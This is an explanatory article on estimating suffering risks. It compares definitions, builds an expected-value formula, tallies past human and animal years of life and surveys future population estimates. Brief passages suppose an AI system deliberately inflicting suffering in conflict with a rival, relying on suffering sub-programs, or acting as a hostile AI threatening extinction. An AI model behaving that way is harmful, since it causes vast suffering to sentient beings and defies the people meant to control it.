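# Estimates of the probability and scale of suffering risks

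## What an estimate of suffering risk measures

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of a future that contains suffering on an astronomical scale. The idea comes from the study of humanity's long-term prospects and depends on how large the future population could be. If people, their descendants or their machines settle other planets and star systems, they may create far more creatures than have ever lived on Earth. These might include humans, animals and digital minds, which run on computers and may or may not be able to feel. If even a small fraction of them lived in misery, the total suffering could exceed anything in history.

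The literature on suffering risks is young and small. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks*, a profile from a careers advice organisation, estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on the problem. Tomasik, one of the first writers on the subject, described several ways that suffering could occur on an astronomical scale in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011): settlers could introduce wild animals to lifeless planets, scientists could run simulations detailed enough to contain feeling beings, or an artificial intelligence could rely on sub-programs that suffer as they work. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts the possible causes by how agents are involved. Suffering may be a side effect of something else that a civilisation wants, as it is in factory farming. It may be inflicted deliberately, by a cruel dictator or by an AI system in conflict with a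 rival. Or it may occur without anyone's intervention, as the suffering of wild animals does on Earth and perhaps elsewhere.

Some of these writers have tried to estimate how likely such futures are and how much suffering they would contain. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

### Two definitions

The older definition compares future suffering with past suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use the term for severe suffering of astronomical extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong has nearly the same wording.

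*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, last edited 2019), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Here, "significant" instead means significant relative to expected future suffering, which is roughly the average over all the ways the future might go, weighted by likelihood. The definition includes only "action-relevant" suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control, so it excludes suffering in a galaxy that nothing from Earth could ever affect.

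*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) uses the newer definition. In the conference talk *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), the speaker gives the older definition, but an introductory note above the talk gives the newer one.

An event can be an s-risk under one definition but not the other. The older definition uses the suffering in history as a fixed threshold, which a large enough civilisation would exceed almost automatically. Suppose a future has 10^35 inhabitants (a 1 followed by 35 zeros) and only one in a billion is in agony. That is still 10^26 beings in agony, so the future contains an s-risk in the older sense however well everyone else is doing. The newer definition's threshold rises with the amount of suffering at stake. It includes only events that make up a large part of the suffering anyone could hope to prevent, which is useful to people deciding what to work on.

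If the threshold for an s-risk depends on expected future suffering, becoming more worried about one disaster raises the threshold for all others. A second, unrelated disaster may then no longer count as an s-risk, although nothing about it has changed. To judge an event against this threshold, it makes sense to compare the future with the event to the future without it, and ask whether the difference in suffering is large relative to the expected total. Measuring how far the event would raise suffering above the expected total would not work for a terrible event that is nearly certain, because the expectation already includes it and its arrival would hardly raise the total further.

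Neither definition requires the future to be bad on balance. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. That is more than a thousand trillion unhappy beings for every human alive today, but there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Most people who think happiness can offset suffering would call this future very good.

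Althaus and Gloor count the event as an s-risk but not as an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the latter term for outcomes that wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. The event leaves that potential almost intact, although the future would be better still if the 10^25 were happy too. The example meets the older definition of an s-risk as it stands, but it meets the newer one only if the rest of the future holds little suffering. If one in a million of the 10^35 were equally miserable, there would already be 10^29 unhappy beings, and the event would add only 0.01 per cent to the total.

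Some people use the term more narrowly. In a reply to *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one researcher with experience in the field says they have no perfectly clear definition, but generally reserve the term for astronomical suffering that is enough to make the value of the future negative. Outcomes that meet this much stricter definition are less likely. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen so far, but guesses that the chance of an outcome worse than extinction is very low.

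### Three questions

The probability of a suffering risk might refer to several different things. The simplest is the probability that there will be astronomical suffering at all. This is a question about gross suffering, the total amount in a future, ignoring happiness. Sotala and Gloor call such a case an astronomical suffering outcome, in which at some point a fraction of the population, perhaps a small one, suffers so badly that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.

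Tomasik addresses a different question, whether settling space would cause more suffering than it reduces, and puts the chance that it would at about 70%. He specifies that this refers only to total suffering, so happiness is again left out. The estimate compares a future with settlement to one without it. Settlers might reduce suffering by rescuing wild animals on other planets, if there are any, or by occupying territory that a crueller civilisation would otherwise take.

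Tomasik works through that last possibility with invented numbers. Suppose settlement by aliens causes 1 unit of suffering, and settlement from Earth causes half a unit if humane human values control it and 1 unit if they don't. If each case has a 50% chance, settlement from Earth causes 0.75 units on average. It therefore reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise have come is above 75%. The units are arbitrary, but the calculation shows that nobody can answer this question by looking at one future alone.

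Most people are probably asking whether suffering will outweigh happiness. Answering that question about net welfare, or happiness minus suffering, requires a common scale for the two. Setting the scale means choosing an exchange rate, a moral judgment of how many units of happiness outweigh one unit of suffering. Sotala and Gloor avoid this choice by counting lives. A predominantly happy life scores +1, a predominantly unhappy life −1, and never existing 0. They call an outcome a net suffering outcome if the unhappy outnumber the happy at some point in time, and a pan-generational net suffering outcome if the unhappy outnumber the happy among everyone who will ever live. The method is easy to follow but crude, since a life of torture and a life slightly more bad than good both score −1.

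Daniel imagines a universe in which suffering fills one quarter and happiness fills the rest. This universe certainly contains astronomical suffering. Whether the suffering outweighs the happiness depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. It does not if one unit is enough, but it does for someone who thinks it takes ten. Whether settling the universe made things worse depends on what it would have contained otherwise.

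In a very large future, suffering can outweigh happiness only if there is an astronomical amount of it, unless almost nobody there feels anything. But a future can contain astronomical suffering and still contain more happiness. A person can therefore consistently think that astronomical suffering is likely and that suffering is unlikely to outweigh happiness. Two people who put the probability of "s-risks" at 90% and 1% may not disagree, because the first may be estimating the chance of astronomical suffering and the second the chance that suffering outweighs happiness.

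### Credence and expected value

Each of these probabilities is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. Having a credence of 30% in a claim means, roughly, being as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting fires across millions of houses. No such frequency data exist for s-risks, because nobody has observed a civilisation settle space.

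DiGiovanni mentions the lack of direct evidence as one general reason to think s-risks are very improbable. This is not a strong reason, because there are no known settled galaxies in which a catastrophe could have been observed. Daniel argues that intuition puts the odds of such events too low, because people judge likelihood by how easily they can recall an example, and here there are none. The same bias can also make the odds seem too high. Daniel opens the talk with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded mind by making it experience months of solitary confinement in seconds. A listener who remembers the scene may well find such futures more likely than the evidence warrants. Daniel proposes using everything known about technology, incentives and history to assign probabilities to the ways the future might unfold. The result is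 still a judgment, and there is no track record of similar forecasts to check it against.

A probability also leaves out how much suffering is at stake. To account for both, writers use expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1% chance of a million units of suffering and a 99% chance of none has an expected value of 10,000 units. This is not a forecast, since 10,000 units is not a possible outcome.

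Applied to suffering, the sum runs over scenarios, which must not overlap and must between them cover every possibility:

expected suffering = sum over all scenarios of (p × N × T × f × i × w)

- p is the probability of the scenario, in practice somebody's credence.
- N is the average number of beings alive at any one time.
- T is the number of years the scenario lasts. N × T gives the population in individual-years, each of which is one year of life of one being.
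- f is the share of their time that the beings spend suffering.
- i is the intensity of the suffering, on a scale where some reference pain scores 1.
- w is the moral weight, or how much one being's welfare counts relative to a human's, given equal time.

The result is a number of years of human suffering at the reference intensity. A scenario with humans, chickens and digital minds needs a separate line for each, since they will differ in most of these factors. An estimate can count the same thing twice, for instance if a low moral weight for chickens already reflects a belief that their pains are mild and the intensity is then set low as well. Because the factors multiply, the line for digital minds is zero if they cannot feel, however many there are, and a thousandfold error in any one factor produces a thousandfold error in that scenario's total.

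### An invented example

Suppose the future can go only three ways: humanity stays on Earth, it settles space and thrives, or it settles space and a great many digital minds suffer there. All the numbers in this example are made up.

| | Earth only | Thriving settlement | Grim settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Beings alive at a time | 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| Years | 10^6 | 10^6 | 10^6 |
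| Share of time suffering | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Intensity | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Moral weight | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Suffering if it happens | 10^15 | 10^22 | 10^25 |
| Probability × suffering | 5.9 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^21 | 10^23 |

Expected suffering is the sum of the last row, about 1.04 × 10^23. The grim future accounts for 96% of this total even though its probability is only 1%, while the Earth-only future, the most likely of the three, accounts for almost none.

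If all suffering on Earth so far amounts to 10^20 of the same units (another invented figure), both settled futures exceed it. The thriving one contains a hundred times as much, although its inhabitants suffer for less than an hour a year. Both therefore qualify as suffering risks under the older definition. Under the newer one, the grim future clearly qualifies, but the thriving one is doubtful at best because its suffering is only about 4% of the expected total.

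By the older standard, the chance of astronomical suffering is 41%. The chance that settlement, if it happens, adds suffering is 100%, because both settled futures contain more suffering than the Earth-only one and the example has no alien animals to rescue. To compare suffering with happiness, suppose that the beings are happy for half of their time in the first two futures and a tenth of it in the grim one, that their happiness has intensity 1, and that one unit of happiness cancels one unit of suffering. Suffering then outweighs happiness only in the grim future, which has a 1% chance, and expected happiness is nearly 200 times expected suffering.

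## How much suffering there has been so far

The older definition of a suffering risk compares future suffering with all the suffering on Earth so far, so applying it requires an estimate of past suffering. One way to estimate this is to add up the years lived by all the individuals in each group of animals, then estimate how much of that time they spent suffering. The result depends mostly on which animals can suffer, because small animals vastly outnumber large ones and have existed for much longer than humans.

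### Humans

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. It starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, assumes steady growth between benchmark dates, and applies a birth rate to each period. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, rounds an earlier version of this estimate to 100 billion.

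*The scope of human experience* (Fabiano and Clare, 2023) converts births into life-years by multiplying the births in each period by the life expectancy at the time. The total is 3.7 trillion life-years, or an average of 31 years per person. This is probably too high. In a population of stable size, the average lifespan is roughly one divided by the birth rate, so PRB's rate of 80 births a year per 1,000 people before 1 CE implies a lifespan of about 12 years. Fabiano and Clare have good evidence that people lived longer than that, but if they did, fewer births would have sustained the same population. The total also includes the years that people now alive have yet to live.

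Fabiano and Clare estimate 2.5 trillion years of human life so far, using the short lifespans that fit the Population Reference Bureau's (PRB's) birth figures. Adding up PRB's population figures over time gives about 2 trillion without assuming a lifespan. *The funnel of human experience*, a 2018 blog post, gives 1.65 trillion. A round figure of 3 trillion, or 100 billion lives of 30 years each, is of the same order of magnitude, and the remaining uncertainty is tiny compared with what follows.

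### Farmed animals

Statistics on farmed animals often give the number killed each year, which can be much larger than the number alive at one time. For example, American farmers killed about 9.2 billion meat chickens in 2010, but only about 1.1 billion were alive at any moment because many live for about six weeks, according to Tomasik's *How many wild animals are there* on Reducing Suffering. Worldwide, about 24 billion farmed land animals were alive in 2007, and 18 billion of them were chickens. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that there are also about 13 farmed fish for every living human, or roughly 100 billion.

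Past livestock numbers are better estimated from the human population than by assuming today's 24 billion for all 10,000 years of farming, since the roughly 5 million people alive in 8000 BCE cannot have kept billions of chickens. Humans have lived a total of roughly 2 trillion years since then. Three farmed land animals per person, which is close to today's ratio and probably too high for the past, would add 6 trillion animal-years. A hundred billion farmed fish over 30 years would add another 3 trillion, bringing the total for humans and farmed animals to about 10^13 individual-years.

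Farming may still account for some of the worst suffering per animal, but it has not lasted long enough to add much to the total if wild animals count too. The philosopher Kahane, in *Was Evolution Worth It?*, likewise thinks factory farming is too recent to have changed the past balance of good and bad dramatically.

### Wild vertebrates

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is the most systematic census of life on Earth. It mainly covers biomass, but its supplement also gives numbers of individuals. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, there are 10^15 fish and 10^11 wild birds. These figures lie within the ranges Tomasik compiled earlier, partly because the two sets of estimates share some sources.

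Other counts are much lower. Live Science's *How many animals have ever existed on Earth?* gives 3.5 trillion fish, about 300 times fewer. Tomasik estimates that there are 10^11 to 10^12 wild mammals, but a critic he cites estimates about 25 billion after correcting for biologists' tendency to study places where animals are plentiful.

Fish probably first appeared around 480 million years ago. If there were always 10^15 of them, they have lived about 5 × 10^23 years in total. Live Science's lower population figure would make the total 2 × 10^21. Mammals and birds are fewer and more recent. If there were 5 × 10^11 of them for 200 million years, they have lived 10^20 years in total, which is still more than 30 million times the human total.

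### Insects and other invertebrates

Many sources put the number of insects alive at 10^18 or 10^19. Tomasik traces the figure to the entomologist C. B. Williams, who in 1960 extrapolated from soil samples at a research station in south-east England. The samples held 200 to 400 million insects per acre, or about 5 to 10 per square centimetre. At that density, the world's land surface would hold about 8 × 10^18. Williams thought the number was between 10^17 and 10^19 and took 10^18 as a working hypothesis. The counts probably included mites, which are not insects, and springtails, which biologists no longer classify as insects.

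A much larger study, *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023), has since given a similar total. (Arthropods are animals with jointed legs and an external skeleton, such as insects, spiders and crabs.) It gathered about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. To estimate the number of soil arthropods, it multiplied the average density in each type of habitat by that habitat's area. Densities ranged from about 1,000 animals per square metre in deserts to 200,000 in northern forests. The total was about 10^19 soil arthropods, with a range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^19, and those living above ground add little to it. Few of the measurements came from poor countries, and a disproportionate number came from seasons when arthropods are abundant, so the true error may be larger than the range suggests.

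More than 95% of these animals are mites and springtails, which leaves at most about 5 × 10^17 soil insects and other larger arthropods, including about 5 × 10^16 ants. The popular figure of 10^19 insects is therefore about 20 times too high, although it is a good estimate for all land arthropods. A separate census, *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails*, found about 2 × 10^18 springtails, close to Rosenberg and colleagues' estimate of 3 × 10^18.

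If 10^19 land arthropods had been alive at any one time over the past 400 million years, they would have lived a combined 4 × 10^27 years, more than a thousand trillion for every year of human life. Insects would account for at most 2 × 10^26 of those years. The sea holds even more arthropods, mostly small crustaceans such as copepods. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that there are 10^20 marine arthropods and 10^21 nematodes, tiny worms that make up only about 1% of animal biomass but outnumber all other animals. Over 500 million years, populations of that size would have lived 5 × 10^28 years for marine arthropods and 5 × 10^29 for nematodes.

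### Have the numbers stayed constant?

All the totals for wild animals are based on the assumption that there were always about as many as there are now. For humans, the same assumption would give 1.5 × 10^15 human-years (eight billion people over 190,000 years), about 500 times too many. The assumption is more plausible for large groups of wild animals, whose numbers depend on how much food the planet produces, but it needs checking.

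Bar-On and colleagues compare present biomass with rough estimates for the time before humans had much effect on it. The biomass of wild land mammals has fallen by about six-sevenths, though their numbers may have fallen less, since hunting and extinction hit large animals hardest. Fish biomass has fallen by perhaps an eighth, and plant biomass by about half. None of these changes reaches a factor of ten, but they cover only the last 50,000 years or so, a tiny part of the period in question.

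Newberry reports that mass extinctions occur every 30 to 100 million years, which would mean at most about 13 in 400 million years. Even if each had left the land without arthropods for a million years, the total would fall by only about 3%. A slow rise in arthropod numbers would reduce it more. If numbers had risen steadily from zero to their present level, the total would be half as large. If they had averaged a tenth of today's level, it would be a tenth as large, which is still over a hundred trillion arthropod-years for each human-year.

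A better method would reconstruct past food production. Carleton University's *How much life existed on Earth* describes how researchers did this for all life by estimating how much organic matter photosynthesis and similar processes have ever produced. From the present ratio of production to cells, they inferred that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have existed. Most were microbes, so the result doesn't directly measure animal numbers, but a similar calculation for insects or fish would not have to assume that their numbers stayed constant.

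### From years lived to years of suffering

Converting years of life into years of suffering requires knowing how much of the time animals suffer and how intensely. There is hardly any direct evidence on either for wild animals, and the debate has mostly been about whether their lives are good or bad on balance.

The main argument that most animals' lives are bad starts from how they reproduce. Many fish, amphibians and invertebrates are r-selected, meaning that they produce vast numbers of young and give them little or no care. In a stable population, only about one offspring per parent survives to reproduce, and the rest mostly die early from hunger, disease or predators. If these short lives contain little besides a painful death, then most animals ever born had lives not worth living. Kahane adds that pain during death does not affect reproduction, so evolution does not tend to make it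 milder.

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, dispute the premise that such lives are filled with suffering. Predators often kill quickly, since live prey may escape, and shock may dull the pain. In one experiment, rats became less sensitive to pain after exposure to a cat, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reversed the effect. Very young animals may also feel little or nothing, and those that do feel may enjoy eating and exploring before they die. These are reasons to doubt the premise, but they do not show that early deaths are mild, since some predators eat their prey alive and starvation can take weeks.

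Browning and Veit also argue that a majority of bad lives need not mean a majority of suffering, because the bad lives are so short. They rework an example from the philosopher Oscar Horta, in which a cod lays two million eggs and two of the young survive to adulthood. One egg in ten hatches, and each hatchling has a tenth of an adult's sentience and suffers for ten seconds. That adds up to 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, of extreme suffering at adult intensity. The two survivors live for 16 years each. If extreme suffering scores 100 and the survivors' lives are barely good, at 0.1, their happiness still outweighs the suffering about five to one. (Browning and Veit give more than eight to one, but their inputs do not produce that figure.) But the suffering would outweigh the happiness if each hatchling suffered for a minute instead of ten seconds, or if hatchlings felt as strongly as adults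 do.

#### Arguments from evolution

Some economists have tried to use mathematics to work out whether animals' suffering outweighs their pleasure. In 1995 Yew-Kwang Ng published a model in which pleasure rewards success, suffering punishes failure, and both use up energy. A greater contrast between the two motivates an animal more strongly. If nine animals fail for every one that succeeds, the population spends energy on suffering nine times as often as on pleasure, so the most efficient arrangement makes each failure hurt less than each success pleases. Ng concluded that the nine smaller pains generally still add up to more than the one larger pleasure.

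In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) found an error in this model. In the corrected version, either suffering or enjoyment can predominate. Suppose that the strength of a feeling is the natural logarithm of one plus the energy spent on it, and that ten animals have 30 units of energy between them. The strongest contrast between success and failure comes from giving 19 units to the one successful animal and dividing 11 among the nine failures. This produces 3.0 units of enjoyment and 7.2 of suffering. With only 10 units of energy, the strongest contrast comes from a split of 9 and 1, which produces 2.3 units of enjoyment and 0.9 of suffering. Nobody knows which case is closer to any real species. As Groff stressed in a blog post, *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019), the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates, but it weakens the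 many writings that relied on the 1995 result.

The correction has encouraged a more hopeful argument that if almost all the young of a species will die whatever they do, suffering cannot help them learn to survive, so evolution should have made it weaker. Gloor (2026), in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, calls this the "Evening Out Argument" and rejects it. One reason to doubt it, which Kahane credits to the philosopher Gary O'Brien, is that a mechanism that switched off only the useless pain would itself greatly disadvantage the animal. Gloor thinks that economic reasoning of this kind is weak evidence either way about the balance, and that people should either remain uncertain or study the lives of representative animals.

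#### What the dispute means for the total

The older definition of an s-risk concerns gross suffering, so it does not matter whether happiness outweighs it. Early deaths also matter less to the gross total than to the number of bad lives. In the cod example, the hatchlings suffer for a combined 23 days, before any discount for dim sentience. If the two adults spend 1% of their lives in pain, they suffer for a combined 117 days. The hatchlings would still account for most of the suffering if their pain were many times more intense, or if they took hours rather than seconds to die.

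A proper calculation requires knowing how many members of each species die at each age and how much they suffer by then. Reducing Suffering's *Estimating aggregate wild animal suffering from reproductive age and births per female* offers a rough calculator. Biologists have seldom compiled such mortality tables, so the calculator estimates one from the adult lifespan and the number of eggs per mother. The amount of suffering at each age remains a guess. Raising the assumed share of time spent suffering from 0.1% to 50% increases the total years of suffering 500-fold, which is far less than the factor of more than 10^17 that comes from counting every animal instead of humans alone.

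### Published totals

There appears to be no published estimate of all past suffering in individual-years. Kahane comes closest, writing that "quadrillions (perhaps quintillions)" of sentient beings suffered in the course of evolution. He notes that the real number may be larger, and it almost certainly is. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that a quadrillion (10^15) fish are alive today. Mammals and birds alone have probably lived about 10^20 years in total, and since most of them are small and short-lived, that implies well over a quintillion (10^18) individuals.

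Live Science estimates that about 4.5 × 10^27 animals have ever existed, most of them insects, but does not address whether they suffered. The figure's closeness to the 4 × 10^27 arthropod-years above is a coincidence. The article multiplies an estimated 385 million insect species, living and extinct, by 10^19 individuals per species. That would be correct only if every species had once had as many members as all of today's insects combined. The article also counts animals rather than years of life. Many insects live only weeks or months, so the number that have ever lived should be well above the number of insect-years.

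### A benchmark for past suffering

The table below lists the estimates of years lived. Each row includes the animals in the rows above it, and the totals are rounded. A year of a mite's life counts the same as a year of a human's, because how to weigh the welfare of different animals is a separate question.

If only human suffering counts, the threshold for an s-risk is low. Ten billion people living on Earth for another 10,000 years would add 10^14 individual-years, about 30 times the human total so far. If they suffered as much of the time as people have in the past, their suffering could far exceed all past human suffering. If animal suffering also counts, even a huge civilisation might not reach that threshold. A population of 10^20 lasting a million years would live 10^26 individual-years, 200 times the total so far for vertebrates but only a fortieth of the total when all land arthropods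 are included.

| Animals that can suffer | Alive at one time | Period | Individual-years so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 8 × 10^9 today, far fewer in the past | 190,000 years | 3 × 10^12 |
| Humans and farmed animals | about 10^11 today, far fewer in the past | mostly recent | 10^13 |
| All mammals and birds | 5 × 10^11 | 200 million years | 10^20 |
| All vertebrates | 10^15 | 480 million years | 5 × 10^23 |
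| Vertebrates and insects | up to 5 × 10^17 | 400 million years for insects | up to 2 × 10^26 |
| Vertebrates and all land arthropods | 10^19 | 400 million years for arthropods | 4 × 10^27 |
| Vertebrates and all arthropods, including marine | 10^20 | 500 million years | 5 × 10^28 |
| All of these and nematodes | 10^21 | 500 million years | 5 × 10^29 |

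## How many sentient beings the future could hold

Whether the future could contain more suffering than the past depends first on how many beings will live in it (N in the formula for expected suffering) and for how long (T). Newberry estimates the expected number of future lives at 10^30, and found no serious earlier attempt to estimate it.

Newberry measures future populations in "human-life-equivalents" and assumes that this unit will keep its moral meaning even if humanity's descendants evolve into something else or run on computers. Newberry counts 11 billion people alive at one time as 11 billion lives per century, which implies that each life lasts 100 years. At that length, 10^30 lives is 10^32 individual-years, about 200 times the total for all animals so far, including nematodes.

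### From Earth to other galaxies

In Newberry's first scenario, humanity stays on Earth. Judging by how long humans have already survived, the species would probably last at least another 87,000 years if natural disasters were the only threat. Other mammal species last 1 to 10 million years. Newberry uses an estimate of one million years for humanity. With a population of 11 billion, the UN's projection for 2100, about 10^14 people would live during that time. Most of the expert estimates Newberry cites put the risk of human extinction in the next century between 1% and 20%, but Newberry does not shorten the million years to reflect this. A self-inflicted catastrophe could reduce the estimate by at most a million years, whereas a civilisation that learned to protect itself might last the billion years for which Earth can support life.

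This future would contain about 3,000 times as many human-years as the past, but still far fewer years of life than mammals and birds have already lived.

In the second scenario, humanity fills the Solar System. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so Newberry multiplies Earth's population by two billion, which gives 2 × 10^19 people. This population lasts between a million years and the five billion the Sun has left, or about 2.5 billion on average. The total is roughly 10^27 lives.

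The third scenario lasts 2.5 trillion years and extends to the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion stars. Newberry says the population is the Solar System's multiplied by the number of stars, and gives 10^25. But 2 × 10^19 times 10^11 is 2 × 10^30, so the printed figure is about 200,000 times too low. The mistake carries over to the fourth scenario, in which humanity settles about four billion of the galaxies that it could physically reach.

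Digital minds would increase all these numbers, if they can feel. Newberry assumes that each needs 20 watts, like a human brain, and that 1% of the available sunlight goes to running them. On these assumptions, the Sun's output would support about 2 × 10^23 digital minds. This is far more than the number of biological humans because the biological estimate allows much more sunlight per person. Eleven billion people on a planet that receives 170,000 terawatts of sunlight have about 16 megawatts each, compared with 2 kilowatts for a digital mind, including the 99% that goes unused.

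The table gives Newberry's published estimates of the number of lives in each scenario. The last column shows the probability at which a scenario would contribute 10^30 expected lives by itself.

| Scenario | Lives per century | Lives in total | Credence that yields 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^10 | 10^14 | impossible |
| Earth, digital | 10^14 | 10^18 | impossible |
| Solar System | 10^19 | 10^27 | impossible |
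| Solar System, digital | 10^23 | 10^30 | 100% |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^36 | one in a million |
| Milky Way, digital | 10^34 | 10^45 | 10^-15 |
| Reachable galaxies | 10^35 | 10^45 | 10^-15 |
| Reachable galaxies, digital | 10^44 | 10^54 | 10^-24 |

Newberry invites readers to supply their own credences and does not state the ones behind the 10^30 estimate. The credence in the largest scenario must have been at most 10^-24, because anything higher would have pushed the total above 10^30. Such a low credence is hard to reconcile with Newberry's remark that it would be unduly sceptical to think travel between galaxies close to impossible. A reader who gave the largest scenario a 1% chance would get an expected 10^52 lives, with less than a millionth of them coming from all the other scenarios combined.

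Greaves and MacAskill (2021) conclude in *The case for strong longtermism* that when scenarios differ in size by so many powers of ten, the largest one with any credence at all tends to determine the expected total. On Newberry's figures, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, however the remaining credence is divided. Greaves and MacAskill use a deliberately low 10^24 as their main estimate, with 10^18 and 10^14 as more cautious alternatives. The 10^14 estimate excludes space settlement and digital minds.

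Newberry also gives an example for a very sceptical reader, who thinks settlement of the Solar System has a 1 in 10,000 chance and anything larger has no chance. In this example, a trillionth of future resources go to digital minds, which are a billion times as efficient as biological ones. The published answer is 10^28 lives, but these inputs give about 10^23, which is 10^27 divided by 10,000, plus a negligible number of digital minds. The lower figure is still about a trillion times the number of people born so far.

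### Bostrom's figures

One of Bostrom's best-known estimates, from the 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, is about 10^38 human lives for each century that civilisation occupies the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way. It assumes 10^13 stars, each powering a computer that performs 10^42 operations per second. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* gives the same speed for a computer with the mass of a large planet, and puts the human brain at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. At 10^17 operations per second per mind, each star supports 10^25 minds and the supercluster supports 10^38.

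The second figure, 10^58, is a total over all time. It comes from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and a LessWrong post, *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, reproduces the calculation. The number of reachable stars depends on how fast probes can travel, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Pablo (2022), on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Bostrom's range as 10^18 to 10^20 stars. If a tenth of 10^20 stars had a habitable planet, and each planet supported a billion people for a billion years, there would be about 10^35 biological lives.

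For digital minds, Bostrom starts from energy:

- A star like the Sun gives off about 10^26 watts, which a civilisation could capture by surrounding it with solar collectors.
- Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A computer close to this limit could perform about 10^47 operations per second on one star's power.
- With 10^20 stars, that makes 10^67 operations per second. Stars shine for about 10^18 seconds, so the total is 10^85 operations.
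- Emulating a human brain takes perhaps 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^27 for a life of 100 years.
- Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

*Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading notes on the book, gives the same two totals of 10^85 operations and 10^58 lives.

Each of these minds would run on about a thousandth of a watt, 20,000 times less than Newberry allows. Bostrom also assumes that all of a star's light is used, while Newberry assumes 1%. Together these assumptions account for a roughly millionfold difference in the number of minds per star. Bostrom regards 10^58 as a lower bound on what is physically possible, since computers could do more with the same energy if they waited for the universe to cool. But as Newberry points out, Bostrom's figures concern how many people could exist, not how many to expect.

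### Will civilisation last long enough?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that such totals leave out the chance of extinction along the way. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and adding this up over all future centuries gives an expected future of (1 − r)/r centuries. Several well-known estimates put the risk this century at nearly 20%, and if it stayed at that level, humanity could expect about four more centuries.

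| Scenario (biological humans) | Risk ignored | 20% per century | 1% per century | 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

Even these reduced figures are too high, because Thorstad spreads the population evenly over time, which treats the Milky Way as full from the first century. If settling it takes 100,000 years, the chance of surviving that long is about 37% if the risk stays at 0.1% per century, 1 in 23,000 if it stays at 1%, and 10^-97 if it stays at 20%.

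The usual answer is that the risk will not stay so high. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in danger now because its technology has advanced faster than its ability to handle it, but will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. The expected future is then about 3,300 centuries instead of four. But the dangerous period has to be short. If it lasted 50 centuries, a civilisation would be very unlikely to survive it, and the expected future would fall back to about four centuries.

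In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a drop and finds them all weak. The first is that humanity will become wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would reduce the risk so much so quickly. The second comes from a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology, and that the model assumes societies divide their resources optimally. The third reason is space settlement. Colonies would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 this century and the total risk at 1 in 6. An engineered disease or a hostile AI might well reach Mars too. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, but they probably won't exist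 for millennia.

These are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis, but doubt alone does not make the expected future short. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after two centuries. The likely case adds about four centuries to the expected length of the future, and the unlikely case adds about 6,400. Thorstad's argument therefore leads to a small expected population only for someone who is almost certain that lasting safety is impossible.

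Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model by counting in years and letting both risk and growth vary. The risk may stay constant, fall after one or two dangerous periods, or decline gradually. The value of each year, which can stand in for population, may stay constant, level off after rapid growth, or rise in proportion to the time elapsed, its square or its cube. Cubic growth corresponds to a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a steady speed. In one example with constant value, the risk is 20% over the next hundred years and 0.01% a year after that, and everything ends after 10,000 years at the latest, which gives an expected future of about 5,100 years.

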